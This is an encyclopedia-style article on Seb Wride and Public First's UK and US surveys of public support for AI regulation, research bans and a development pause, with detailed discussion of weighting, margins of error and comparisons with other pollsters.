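# Seb Wride and Public First's polling on AI regulation and a pause in AI development

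## Who ran the polls, when, and how

Public First is a British research and policy firm that has polled adults in the United Kingdom and the United States about artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2023. Its questions range from how people use chatbots to whether a machine could be conscious, and include whether government should set up an AI regulator and whether it should ban new AI research. Respondents have generally supported more rules and few have wanted a ban, though the answers vary with the wording of the questions. Seb Wride, who leads the firm's polling, co-wrote its AI reports.

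The first surveys went out a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when neither country had a regulator dedicated to AI. About eight months later, in November 2023, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

### The firm and the authors

Many of Public First's staff come from politics. Rachel Wolf, the chief executive, co-wrote the Conservative Party's 2019 manifesto, and Andy Harrop, a director, ran the Labour-affiliated Fabian Society until 2024. Seb Wride has run the polling team since 2019 and has worked on surveys in more than 30 countries, on subjects that include research funding, net zero and mental health in the pandemic. Public First's *People*, the staff page, lists Wride as a Partner who leads the Data and Polling practice. ITIF's *Seb Wride*, a profile on an American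 think tank's website, also has the title Partner, but Public First's *Seb Wride*, a separate biography, still has Director of Polling.

Wride co-wrote the AI reports. Jonathan Dupont, Wride and Vinous Ali wrote the British report of 2023, and Jude Wilson joined them for the American one. Dupont, Ali, Amy Price, Wride and Denise Baron wrote both 2024 editions. Dupont is a Partner who came from the think tank Policy Exchange. Ali headed Public First's technology practice and had earlier worked for techUK, the technology industry's trade body, according to the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge. The bylines do not show who wrote which part, so the opinions in each report should be attributed to all its authors.

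### The polls in date order

For the first British report, *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) surveyed 2,003 UK adults online between 8 and 14 March 2023. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,052 US adults between 8 and 19 March for an American report with the same title. Public First released the tables for both countries on 30 March. On the same day, Murphy (2023) gave the American sample as 2,053 in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but the one-person difference does not affect any percentage.

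Public First ran four more polls across the two countries a year later, and the results came out in two editions. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported the American findings in May. The British edition, by Dupont and colleagues, came out in July, the month of a general election. Its survey was finished before the prime minister called that election on 22 May, so the answers describe opinion under the outgoing Conservative government. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI*, the press release for the British edition from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gives the sample as over 2,000 adults and describes the survey as a partnership between Public First and the Center for Data Innovation. The Center is part of ITIF, the think tank that hosts Wride's profile, and the Center's staff wrote the forewords to both editions.

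Public First did its later polling for a news organisation, POLITICO. In April 2026 it surveyed Americans for the POLITICO Poll series. Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 3 May in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*, an article about the money that AI and cryptocurrency groups were spending on the congressional elections. Viral Trends Report's copy of the article, *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), names Public First as the pollster and does not mention Wride. Public First also surveyed 2,007 UK adults online for POLITICO between 13 and 17 August (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for POLITICO*). It is unconfirmed whether the firm also ran the POLITICO Poll of September 2026.

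### The open letter came after the first polls

In the same month as the first polls, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter in which it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest model, on 14 March. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. They did not ask for an end to AI research in general.

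The letter is dated 22 March 2023. The British fieldwork had closed eight days earlier and the American fieldwork three days earlier, so neither poll can show a reaction to it. Readers could miss this because the tables appeared on 30 March, when the letter was in the news.

The 2024 polls came after the letter, but comparing the two years cannot isolate its effect because too much else had happened. Between the two surveys, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT more than once rose from 19 to 43 per cent in the UK and from 20 to 35 per cent in the US. A person whose opinion changed over that year might have been influenced by the letter, the Bletchley summit or a bad answer from a chatbot.

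The letter also called for something narrower than the policy Public First tested. The firm's 2023 and 2024 questionnaires included a ban on new AI research, which would cover a university project as well as a giant commercial model, so someone could reject the ban and still support the letter. Daniel Castro, the director of the Center for Data Innovation, blurred this distinction in the foreword to the 2024 American edition by describing the letter as a demand for a six-month pause "on AI research".

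### Online panels and weighting

Public First carries out these surveys online. Online pollsters usually draw on opt-in panels, which are groups of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, often for a small reward. Panel members differ from the population, and those who reply may include too many older people or too few from one region. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on chosen traits.

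Public First weighted both March 2023 surveys using iterative proportional fitting, or raking. This method adjusts the sample to match the population on one trait, then on the next. The second adjustment slightly upsets the first, so the process is repeated until the sample matches the population on all the traits at once.

In an invented example, half of a country's adults are under 50 and 40 per cent live in the North, but a sample of 100 people has only 40 under 50 and 30 northerners. The first step multiplies the weights of people under 50 by 50/40 and everyone else's by 50/60. This corrects the age split but leaves northerners at 29.2 per cent, so the second step multiplies their weights by 40/29.2 and southerners' by 60/70.8. That lowers the under-50s' share to 48.9 per cent, so the two steps are repeated.

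| Group | People in sample | After age step | After region step | After repeated rounds | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, North | 10 | 12.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 1.76 |
| Under 50, South | 30 | 37.5 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 1.08 |
| 50 and over, North | 20 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 1.12 |
| 50 and over, South | 40 | 33.3 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 0.69 |

Suppose 40 per cent of the young northerners, 50 per cent of the young southerners and 70 per cent of everyone aged 50 and over support some policy. Overall support would be 61 per cent in the raw sample and 58 per cent in the weighted sample.

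Raking corrects a sample only on the traits that the pollster includes. In the notes to both 2023 reports, Public First lists age and gender, region, and social grade, a British classification based on occupation. Age and gender are "interlocking", meaning that the firm set a target for each combination, such as women aged 18 to 24. The list for the American survey does not include race, education or past vote. Other pollsters in the United States do use these, including Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo (2026), who weighted the online sample in *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* by all three. If Public First's American panel had too many graduates, or too many supporters of one party, the published weights might not have corrected this. Weighting of this kind also does not correct for interest in technology, which might well be higher among people who answer online surveys.

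### How precise the figures are

Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by chance. The usual measure is the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence: if pollsters repeated the same survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. For a proportion p in a simple random sample of n people, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

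The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. For a poll of 2,000 respondents, it is then about 2.2 percentage points either way. The margin is larger for subgroups, such as one party's voters or one age band, because they have fewer respondents. For a subgroup of 250, it is about 6.2 points.

A difference between two figures is less certain than either figure alone, because both can be off. A change of less than about 3 points between two polls of 2,000 people, such as those of 2023 and 2024, could easily be chance. A gap between two subgroups of 250 people could easily be chance unless it is close to 9 points.

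These are minimum figures because weighting makes a few respondents count for much more than others, so the result depends more on who those few happen to be. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the survey increase the variance. In the invented example above it is about 1.1, so the 100 respondents give as precise a result as 91 unweighted ones.

Real surveys often have larger margins of error than the simple formula gives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults, had a design effect of 1.68, which raises the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, AP-NORC (2026) reported a margin of 2.9 points for the whole sample and 6.6 for its 405 independents, where the simple formula gives 2.1 and 4.9. If Public First's polls had a design effect of 1.5, the margin would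 be roughly 2.7 points for 2,000 people and 7.6 for 250.

The margin of error assumes random selection. The Annenberg survey used a probability-based panel, whose organisers choose at random whom to invite, but the members of an opt-in panel are not chosen this way. If they differ from other people in ways that the weights miss, every result is skewed in the same direction, and a larger sample does not help. The margin for an opt-in poll is best read as a rough guide to chance error, which does not include this bias.

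### What a sponsor can influence

A client or partner can suggest topics, propose wording and decide which results to promote. POLITICO's April poll, for example, covered AI alongside cryptocurrency and campaign spending, which suited an article about the midterm elections. The 2024 surveys included a forced-choice question, in which respondents had to pick between two goals presented as conflicting. The question mentioned China as the country that might take the lead if development slowed, and leaving China out might well have produced different answers. There is no sign that the Center for Data Innovation wrote that wording, but it had a position on the subject. ITIF says its mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation", and Castro argued in the foreword that the United States must stay at the frontier of AI development.

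The influence on emphasis is easier to see. In a passage about AI in the foreword to the British edition, Ayesha Bhatti, an analyst at the Center, welcomed the finding that a majority of adults were optimistic about the impact of "the technology". That majority, 53 per cent, was optimistic about technology in general. When Public First asked about AI, 39 per cent thought it would make society better and 31 per cent thought it would make society worse. ITIF's headline, that Britons were more optimistic than not, fits those numbers. It fits less well with the answers about people's own lives, where the largest group, 40 per cent, expected no effect.

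The 2023 reports do not name a sponsor. Public First does name clients elsewhere. For example, *New Polling for SSE* (Fung, 2026) states that the energy company SSE commissioned a survey on electrification. The firm probably paid for the 2023 polls itself, though it does not say so in the reports. It belongs to the British Polling Council, whose rules require members to disclose who commissioned a published poll and to release the full questions and tables.

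The tables show the exact wording, the share who answered "don't know" and the size of each subgroup. They also let a reader find mistakes, including some in the American report of 2023. In the report's summary, Dupont and colleagues put support for banning AI tools at 63 per cent for school exams and 41 per cent for homework, which are the British figures. The main text gives 55 and 36 per cent. On when human-level AI will arrive, the error seems to be in the main text, which repeats the British average expectation of 2030 to 2039, while the summary gives 2023 to 2029.

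## Support for regulation when each policy is asked about alone

### A new regulator for AI models

In March 2023 Public First gave British and American respondents a list of possible government policies on AI. The most popular was a new agency "to regulate the use of new AI models", which 62 per cent supported in the UK and 50 per cent in the US. The firm compared this agency to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for British respondents, and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for Americans. Both agencies decide whether a drug may go on sale in their country, and the FDA also covers food.

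Americans rated each policy from 1, a very bad idea, to 7, a very good idea. The tables released by Public First (2023) count everyone who chose 5, 6 or 7 in the 50 per cent who supported the agency. Another 23 per cent chose 1, 2 or 3, 14 per cent chose 4 and 13 per cent did not know. The agency had about twice as many supporters as opponents, but not a clear majority. Some of the support was mild, with 15 per cent choosing 5 and 22 per cent choosing 7. Dupont and colleagues probably counted the British 62 per cent in the same way.

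The 12-point gap between the countries is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Britons may be more willing to regulate, or they may think better of the MHRA than Americans do of the FDA.

An earlier poll, by Monmouth University in January 2023, found 55 per cent in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices (Stein-Perlman, 2023, *The public supports regulating AI for safety*). Forty-one per cent were opposed, far more than the 23 per cent in Public First's poll. Monmouth asked people whether they favoured or opposed the idea, so some who would have given a middle score on Public First's scale probably had to pick a side.

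### The claim of a majority in every group

In the American report, Dupont and colleagues wrote that a majority supported the agency in every demographic they tested, including age, gender, party, education and ethnicity. In the report's summary, they wrote more cautiously of "nearly every demographic". The stronger claim cannot be right if overall support is 50 per cent, because the overall figure is an average of the groups, weighted by size, so if one group is above 50 per cent another must be below it.

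Men and women are the simplest case. Support was 54 per cent among men and 46 per cent among women. The weighted sample had 998 men and 1,052 women, so the average is

(998 × 54 + 1,052 × 46) / 2,050 ≈ 49.9 per cent

Support was also below half in the Northeast (46 per cent) and the South (48 per cent), and among Republicans and several age bands. It was 58 per cent among graduates and 46 per cent among everyone else. Each figure is the sum of three rounded percentages, so it could be off by about a point, but that is too little to make the claim true.

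The notes to the American report don't list race or education among the traits used for weighting, but Public First's tables do. The firm therefore corrected for a surplus of graduates, though not for a surplus of one party's supporters.

The claim nearly holds after excluding people who answered "don't know". Support then rises to about 57 per cent overall, and to more than half in every group in the tables except the 55 people in the "mixed/other" ethnic category. Dupont and colleagues may have excluded these answers without explaining it. They made the same claim about the UK, where overall support of 62 per cent makes a majority in every group at least possible.

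### Who should decide what AI may do

Both surveys also asked who should decide what people are allowed to do with AI, and respondents could tick as many answers as they liked. In the UK the most common answers by far were national governments, regulators and the legal system, while 21 per cent chose developers and 16 per cent chose users.

Dupont and colleagues gave the same ranking for the US, but it does not match the tables. In the US tables, the courts came first with 34 per cent and national governments second with 32. Developers had 26 per cent, users 23 and the United Nations or a similar group 21. An independent regulator came below all of them, at 19 per cent. Only 9 per cent thought nothing should be off limits.

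In the same sample of Americans, 50 per cent supported a new regulatory agency and 19 per cent chose a regulator as the body that decides. The question format explains part of the gap. People often fail to tick everything they agree with, as Dupont and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote about another question, so 19 per cent is probably too low. Someone who wanted an FDA for AI could also have ticked "national governments" instead, since the FDA is part of one. But the 50 per cent probably includes many people who liked the idea of an agency when a pollster suggested it but had no strong wish for one before.

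### The British policy list of 2024

Public First changed the answer options in 2024. British respondents could say that a policy should happen now, that it was not necessary yet but they were open to it later, or that it was a bad idea. The "now" figures are a stricter measure of support than the 2023 scores, because someone with mild or conditional support could choose "later" in 2024 but might have given a 5 in 2023 and counted as a supporter.

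Dupont and colleagues published the ten policies that most people wanted now:

| Policy | Should happen now |
|---|---|
| Require clear labels on AI-generated content | 76% |
| Make AI companies legally liable for any negative outcomes | 70% |
| Require companies to disclose details of their models, such as training data and safety testing | 68% |
| Create an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security | 68% |
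| Ban exports of advanced AI technology to hostile governments | 65% |
| Keep track of data centres and advanced chips that could be used to develop advanced AI | 63% |
| Hold regular global conferences to monitor progress | 61% |
| Ban AI-generated content in political campaigns | 57% |
| Strengthen the safety net for workers likely to be affected | 57% |
| Offer government retraining to people at risk of losing their jobs | 56% |

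These percentages may come from a smaller sample than the "over 2,000" adults in ITIF's press release. *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US* (Murphy, 2024) describes a British poll of 1,010 adults between 2 and 8 May, which may be one of the two that Public First ran in the UK that year. If only one of those two polls included the policy list, the margins of error are wider, but not by enough to put the leading items in doubt.

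Most of the safety policies in the table would give governments information about AI without giving them control over it. The intergovernmental organisation would monitor AI, but the wording doesn't give it the power to forbid a model. A register of data centres and chips would not restrict anyone either, though a government would need one to enforce a licence or to check that a company had stopped training. Liability is stronger, but it applies after the harm. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test its model but is not required to. The phrase "any negative outcomes" is also so broad that it could make a developer pay for a customer's fraud.

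The disclosure policy would require companies to disclose both their training data and their safety testing. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her books would support it, and so would someone who worries about biological weapons. In the 2023 British survey, 37 per cent said that AI companies should always need explicit permission from the creators of the text and images they train on, so the novelist's motive was probably common. Respondents were asked only whether companies should disclose safety testing, so a company that ran no tests could comply by saying so.

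### The missing questions on licensing and testing

Licensing would require a developer to get a government's permission to build or release an advanced model. Mandatory testing would require a model to pass set tests before release. Public First did not ask Americans about either as a general policy in 2023. The tables list five policies: the new agency, a ban on new research, more public funding for research, a tax on the use of AI models and more AI in the school curriculum. Neither licensing nor mandatory testing is among the ten British policies of 2024. If the firm did ask about one of them that year, at most 56 per cent can have wanted it now.

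The closest question in the American tables is about medicine. When Public First first described an AI that could diagnose patients, 47 per cent supported its use and 22 per cent were opposed. The firm then asked about the same idea under various conditions:

| Condition | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| A human doctor double-checks every diagnosis | 68% | 20% |
| The AI explains its diagnosis transparently | 61% | 26% |
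| Patients can choose a human doctor instead | 59% | 26% |
| A peer-reviewed study has shown it to be as reliable as a doctor | 53% | 31% |
| A government regulator has tested and approved it | 49% | 31% |

Approval by a regulator reassured fewer people than any of the other safeguards, which suggests that official approval alone would not have made many people trust an AI system. Americans could also have supported compulsory tests, since someone who opposes AI doctors under every condition might still want the law to require testing.

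Support for an agency like the MHRA is only indirect evidence of support for licensing. The MHRA licenses medicines, so supporters who knew this and took the comparison literally were endorsing something close to a licence for AI models. Others may have known only that it has something to do with safety. The question also referred to regulating the "use" of new models, which could mean handling complaints or fining a company after an accident. Support for an agency like the FDA is even less direct evidence, because new drugs need FDA approval before sale but most foods and cosmetics do not.

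Support for licensing in the UK could be lower than 62 per cent, because some people who want a regulator would not want it to have a veto. It could also be higher, because others might want licences but prefer an existing body to issue them.

### Why a policy offered alone attracts agreement

Each of these questions covered one policy and mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives. A new agency would need public money, and it might delay useful products or favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Respondents who did not think of these drawbacks had little reason to object. In the American survey, 53 per cent even said that people should not be allowed to ask an AI for arguments against democracy. Fewer would probably have supported this restriction if Public First had mentioned free speech.

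The comparison with a familiar institution may also have raised support. People who trust the MHRA to keep dangerous drugs off the market could extend that trust to an agency that does not exist yet. Public First asked all 2,052 Americans the same version of the question, rather than leaving out the comparison for a random half, so its tables cannot be used to measure how much support the FDA's name added. The medical results suggest that the words "government regulator" did not add much, though an unnamed regulator may influence people less than the FDA does.

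Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes, often to be polite or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it is strongest when the choice is between "agree" and "disagree". It may partly explain why British respondents in 2024 backed so many new rules while 56 per cent also agreed that lawmakers should move cautiously.

However, a habit of approving whatever policy is asked about cannot explain most of the 50 per cent support for a regulator in 2023, because the same Americans rated the other policies on the same scale and supported them much less. Support was 33 per cent for a tax on the use of AI models, and 31 per cent each for more research funding and more AI in schools. More people opposed each of these than supported it. The regulator's 17-point lead over the tax is better evidence of what the public wanted than the 50 per cent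 alone.

### Polls that did ask about testing and standards

Deltapoll asked about testing more directly in 2023, ahead of the Bletchley summit. It surveyed nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* and found widespread support for independent testing of powerful AI. The Centre was a British government body, and the government was about to launch its AI Safety Institute. Deltapoll also used an agree-or-disagree question, the format in which people are most likely to agree out of habit.

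In a YouGov poll published in February 2025, 87 per cent of British adults supported a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI, sponsored the poll. The wording made the policy hard to reject, because it mentioned no drawbacks and few people would defend releasing an unsafe product. It also did not say what would count as proof. Developers cannot yet strictly prove that an advanced model is safe, so the law, taken literally, might block new models altogether. Many of the 87 per cent may have had an ordinary safety check in mind.

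In YouGov polling reported in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 71 per cent supported a licensing regime and 74 per cent supported giving the government's AI safety institute the powers of a regulator. ControlAI was promoting these policies, so the figures need some caution, but they are direct evidence on licensing, which Public First's published results leave out. They also suggest that British support for a regulator in 2023 did not depend on the comparison with the MHRA.

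The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey that this British research body ran with the Alan Turing Institute. Of 3,513 UK residents asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72 per cent chose laws and regulation, up from 62 per cent in 2023. People can't always predict what will reassure them, as the American answers on medical AI suggest, but the rise is a sign that the wish for rules had not faded as AI became familiar.

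The best of these questions comes from a much more recent American poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 86 per cent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent were opposed. The university's schools of computing and business collaborated on the poll, and no campaign group took part. The question mentions a drawback, so it does not ask about the policy alone, and the high support is harder to attribute to one-sided wording.

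The result is not directly comparable with the 50 per cent that Public First found in 2023. More than three years had passed, and Quinnipiac University Poll released its figures after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. It also asked about standards, which a person can support without wanting a new government agency. Slower development may also have seemed a benefit rather than a drawback to many of the 53 per cent of Americans in the same poll who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

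## Support for banning, pausing or slowing AI development

Far fewer people wanted to stop AI research than wanted to regulate it. In March 2023 Public First polled people on a list of proposals that included a new regulatory agency and "banning new research into AI", and 20 per cent of British adults and 24 per cent of Americans thought the ban was a good idea. Dupont and colleagues found that about twice as many Britons, 42 per cent, wanted the government to spend more on AI research.

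Public First again used its scale from 1 to 7 to measure how strongly Americans felt about the ban. Ten per cent gave it a 7, the highest score, and 24 per cent gave it a 1. In all, 48 per cent scored it below the midpoint. Men and women supported the ban about equally, but 53 per cent of men scored it below the midpoint, compared with 43 per cent of women. Women more often chose the midpoint or said they did not know.

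The policy was severe, with no end date and no stated conditions for resuming research.

### The 2024 results on a ban

A year later, 17 per cent of British adults wanted a ban now and 40 per cent called it a bad idea. Dupont and colleagues found that 22 per cent of Americans wanted a ban now and 35 per cent called it a bad idea. The ban was the only policy on the British list that more people called a bad idea than wanted now. In the United States, this was also true of a tax on the use of AI models and more government funding for research.

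According to Dupont and colleagues, around half of the British population was open to a ban at some point. That half must include the 17 per cent who wanted one now, since 40 per cent called it a bad idea and only 43 per cent gave any other answer. This means that probably about a third of adults chose "later" and a tenth did not know. Saying "later" commits a respondent to very little, and while some may have had a particular danger in mind, others may just have been unwilling to rule anything out.

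The drop in British support from 20 to 17 per cent may only reflect the "later" option, which was new in 2024 and gave mild supporters another answer to choose.

The American scores show roughly how much the change in answer options could matter. In 2023, only 15 per cent gave the ban a 6 or a 7. If they alone would have said "now", support for an immediate ban rose by 7 points, to 22 per cent in 2024. If everyone who gave it a 5 would also have said "now", support fell by 2 points. The published figures are not enough to tell which is right. American opposition appeared to fall from 48 to 35 per cent, but that comparison has the same problem, because mild opponents could also choose "later".

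The changes could also be due to chance. ITIF's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) gives a sample of over 2,000 for the American survey, but Murphy lists an American poll of 1,007 people, so the policy list may have gone to a smaller sample there, as it may have in the UK. Sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 3 points between a poll of 2,000 and a poll of 1,000 at these levels of support. The British change is no larger than that, and the American one is smaller.

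### No question about a six-month pause

Public First has published no results on the specific pause that the open letter asked for. None of the more than 160 questions in its 2023 American tables is about a pause, and its 2023 and 2024 reports give no result for a six-month halt or one limited to frontier AI.

The 2024 reports could give a different impression. Dupont and colleagues describe the policy list as "everything from clear labelling to a pause on new research", but then give a result for a ban. They may have used "pause" as a softer word for the same item. If the pause was a separate item, the published rankings still limit what its British result could have been. The ban was the only policy that more people called a bad idea than wanted now, so more people must have wanted the pause now than called it a bad idea. The pause also missed the top ten, so at most 56 per cent wanted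 it now.

The American list of 2024 did include a policy that could hold back an advanced model, a requirement for government approval before its release. Dupont and colleagues mention it only in a comparison of the parties. It is not among the ten policies they list as having majority support, or the three that more people rejected than wanted now, so its support was probably in between. The rule would still let companies train models, whereas the letter asked them to stop.

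The ban figures give a rough minimum for support for the letter's proposed pause. People who want to end all new AI research should also accept a six-month halt to part of it, unless they think a pause is too weak. Public First's results do not show how many opponents of the ban would accept the pause.

### The pace of development

Slowing down was more popular than a ban. In March 2023, 33 per cent of Americans wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, 39 per cent wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11 per cent wanted to accelerate. In the 2024 British poll, 40 per cent wanted to slow down, 35 per cent wanted the same pace and 10 per cent wanted to accelerate. In 2024, around a third of Americans wanted to slow down and around a third wanted the same pace.

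In the 2023 American questionnaire, the question about the pace of AI development came straight after questions about the most important benefits and risks of advanced AI. 30 per cent of respondents had picked the risk of an AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation. Each answer option on pace also began with the words "Given the potential risks and benefits". People therefore had reasons for both speed and caution in mind when they answered, although the order may have made some of them think harder about AI than usual.

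Other pollsters found more Americans in favour of slowing down. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a January 2024 survey in which 47 per cent leaned towards slowing down and 24 per cent towards speeding up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an analysis of American attitudes in 2023, reports that 49 per cent thought AI development was too fast and 2.5 per cent thought it was too slow.

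Much of the difference comes from the people in the middle. Public First offered the existing pace as an answer, and that was the most popular choice in its American poll. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who did not pick a direction:

| Poll | Slow down, or too fast | Middle answer | Speed up, or too slow | Slower side's share of those who picked a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
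| Public First, US, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% | 75% |
| AIMS, US, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Verasight, US, January 2024 | 47% | 29% | 24% | 66% |
| Public First, UK, 2024 | 40% | 35% | 10% | 80% |

On this measure, Americans in Public First's poll were more in favour of slowing AI development than those in Verasight's, although the headline figures suggest the opposite. Verasight gave respondents an argument for each side, including that faster AI development could bring better lives and richer economies. That may be why 24 per cent of its respondents leaned towards speeding up, about twice as many as in Public First's poll.

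The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American group that advocates regulation, found even higher support for slowing AI. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites its finding that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. That leaves 20 per cent for all other answers, whereas 55 per cent in Public First's American poll either wanted the same pace or did not know.

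Public First asked Americans about speed again for the POLITICO Poll of April 2026, and 44 per cent said AI was developing too quickly. In October 2026 AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent said "too fast". The 20-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain. Opinion may have shifted in the six months between the polls, but they also differ in method, since AP-NORC uses a probability-based panel.

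"Too fast" is also a judgement about AI, and people who share it may want different things done. A parent who thinks chatbots reached schools too soon might want only a rule for schools, while someone else might want companies to slow down voluntarily. Neither the 44 nor the 64 per cent figure measures support for a pause.

Some people may also doubt that anyone could slow AI down. In Public First's 2025 American survey, Dupont and colleagues found respondents torn over whether this was possible. Those who doubt it have a reason to call a ban a bad idea even if they would be glad to see AI research stop.

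### Superintelligence

In 2024 Public First asked about superintelligence, which it defined as an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Among British adults, 21 per cent thought trying to create one was a good idea, 51 per cent thought it was a bad idea, and 60 per cent said it was dangerous. In the United States, 23 per cent thought it was a good idea.

Forty per cent of respondents in the UK and 44 per cent in the US said they had not known that leading AI labs were trying to build a superintelligence. Their answers may have been first reactions, which could change as people hear more.

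In the UK, 70 per cent of respondents thought people would use a superintelligence to create new weapons, and 38 per cent thought it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. Only 27 per cent expected it to radically speed up economic growth. In the US, 47 per cent thought a superintelligence was likely to seek power for itself.

Public First's question about superintelligence was the closest it came to asking about the most advanced systems alone. About three times as many Britons called pursuing superintelligence a bad idea as wanted to ban all AI research now. Someone can oppose superintelligence without wanting to ban all research, for example because they welcome AI that reads X-rays.

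However, people can think something is a bad idea without wanting it to be illegal, so the 51 per cent does not measure support for a ban on superintelligence. While 24 per cent of British adults put the chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years above 10 per cent, only 17 per cent wanted a research ban now. At least some of those who saw a serious risk of extinction must therefore have preferred a narrower policy, a later one or none.

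The letter's threshold, GPT-4, was also much lower than superintelligence. A company could have broken the proposed pause by training an ordinary chatbot somewhat better than the existing ones.

### What changes when the question is about a pause

In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans about the letter's proposal. Depending on the framing, 58 to 61 per cent supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development and 19 to 23 per cent opposed it. In March, only 24 per cent had supported a ban in Public First's poll. AI changed little in the few weeks between the polls, so the gap of at least 34 points must come mainly from the different questions and from the publicity around the letter.

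The policy in YouGov's question was much milder, since it would last six months and not affect most AI work. Mentioning the letter may also have raised support. Respondents who know little about a subject can follow the experts mentioned in a question, or guess which answer the pollster wants. Survey researchers call this guessing a demand effect.

Two American polls from 2025 found similar support for conditional pauses. In August, Verasight found that 67 per cent favoured a temporary pause until regulation is stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from October, reported that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI not to be developed until it is proven safe, or not to be developed at all.

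| Poll | What would stop | For how long | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, UK and US, March 2023 | All new AI research | No end date | 20% and 24% |
| YouGov, US, spring 2023 | Certain kinds of AI development | Six months | 58–61% |
| Verasight, US, August 2025 | AI development | Until regulation is stronger | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, US, October 2025 | Superhuman AI | Until there is proof of safety, or permanently | 64% |

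The ban is the only policy in the table that offers no way for research to resume, and the only one that explicitly covers all research, including work that most people would welcome. A respondent who likes the idea of AI in medicine has an obvious reason to reject the ban, but much less reason to reject a pause on superhuman AI.

A condition makes a pause easier to accept, partly because few people want to say that companies should build superhuman AI before anyone knows whether it is safe. Support was almost the same in the two 2025 polls, even though their conditions were very different. One new law might satisfy Verasight's condition, while strict proof of safety may never arrive, which would turn the Future of Life Institute's pause into a permanent ban. Many respondents probably saw both pauses as reasonable precautions and did not work out how long they would last.

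Severity alone does not explain the results either. Verasight found that 67 per cent supported a pause in 2025, while only 47 per cent favoured slowing down in January 2024, even though a pause is the stronger measure. Opinion may have shifted in the nineteen months between the two polls. The earlier question also mentioned the benefits of faster development and let respondents take neither side.

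A CBS News poll in September 2026 distinguished more clearly between slowing and stopping, and the prevailing view among Americans was that AI should slow down but not stop. Slowing down needs no end date or condition, and it leaves all kinds of research legal. The CBS result is consistent with the weak support for the ban Public First asked about, but it is harder to reconcile with majorities for a pause, which would stop at least some work for a time. Perhaps many people think of a temporary pause as a way of slowing down.

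### Differences of date, country and sponsor

Wording is the main explanation for these results, but the polls also differ in timing. Most of the surveys that found majorities for a pause or for "too fast" came two or three years after Public First's first poll, when people had seen much more capable AI. If growing alarm were the main cause, support in Public First's own polls should have risen too. But in its 2025 survey, Dupont and colleagues found that Americans were less enthusiastic about adopting specific policies immediately, and more of them called the policies bad ideas. That same year, Verasight and the Future of Life Institute found about two-thirds in favour of a pause. YouGov also found a majority only weeks after Public First's first poll, which suggests that later timing was not necessary for that result.

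These comparison polls are all American. British adults were slightly less likely than Americans to want a research ban in both years, but in 2024 they seem to have been somewhat keener on slowing development. An American majority for a pause is therefore only a rough guide to what Public First would have found by asking Britons the same question.

The Future of Life Institute had written the open letter, so its poll tested a policy close to one it was campaigning for. The wording therefore deserves scrutiny, although YouGov and Verasight found similar levels of support. The survey may also have reached people who already expected rapid progress, or encouraged respondents to expect it. In it, 49 per cent thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years. In Public First's survey of the same year, just over 21 per cent of Americans expected artificial general intelligence, usually taken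 to mean AI that matches humans across most tasks, before the end of the decade. The different terms may explain part of the gap, but people who think such systems are almost here have a more pressing reason to support a pause.

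## How firm the support is, and how it differs by party and age

Public support for more AI rules could count as firm if it survives hearing what a policy would cost, lasts for years, or affects how people vote. Public First tested the effect of a stated cost in Britain in 2024 and in the United States in 2026. It tracked opinion over time only by polling new samples, and its 2023 and 2024 reports do not cover the effect on votes. Wride appears to have published no separate comments on firmness, party or age, so the interpretation of the British results should be credited jointly to Dupont and colleagues.

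### The British forced choice of 2024

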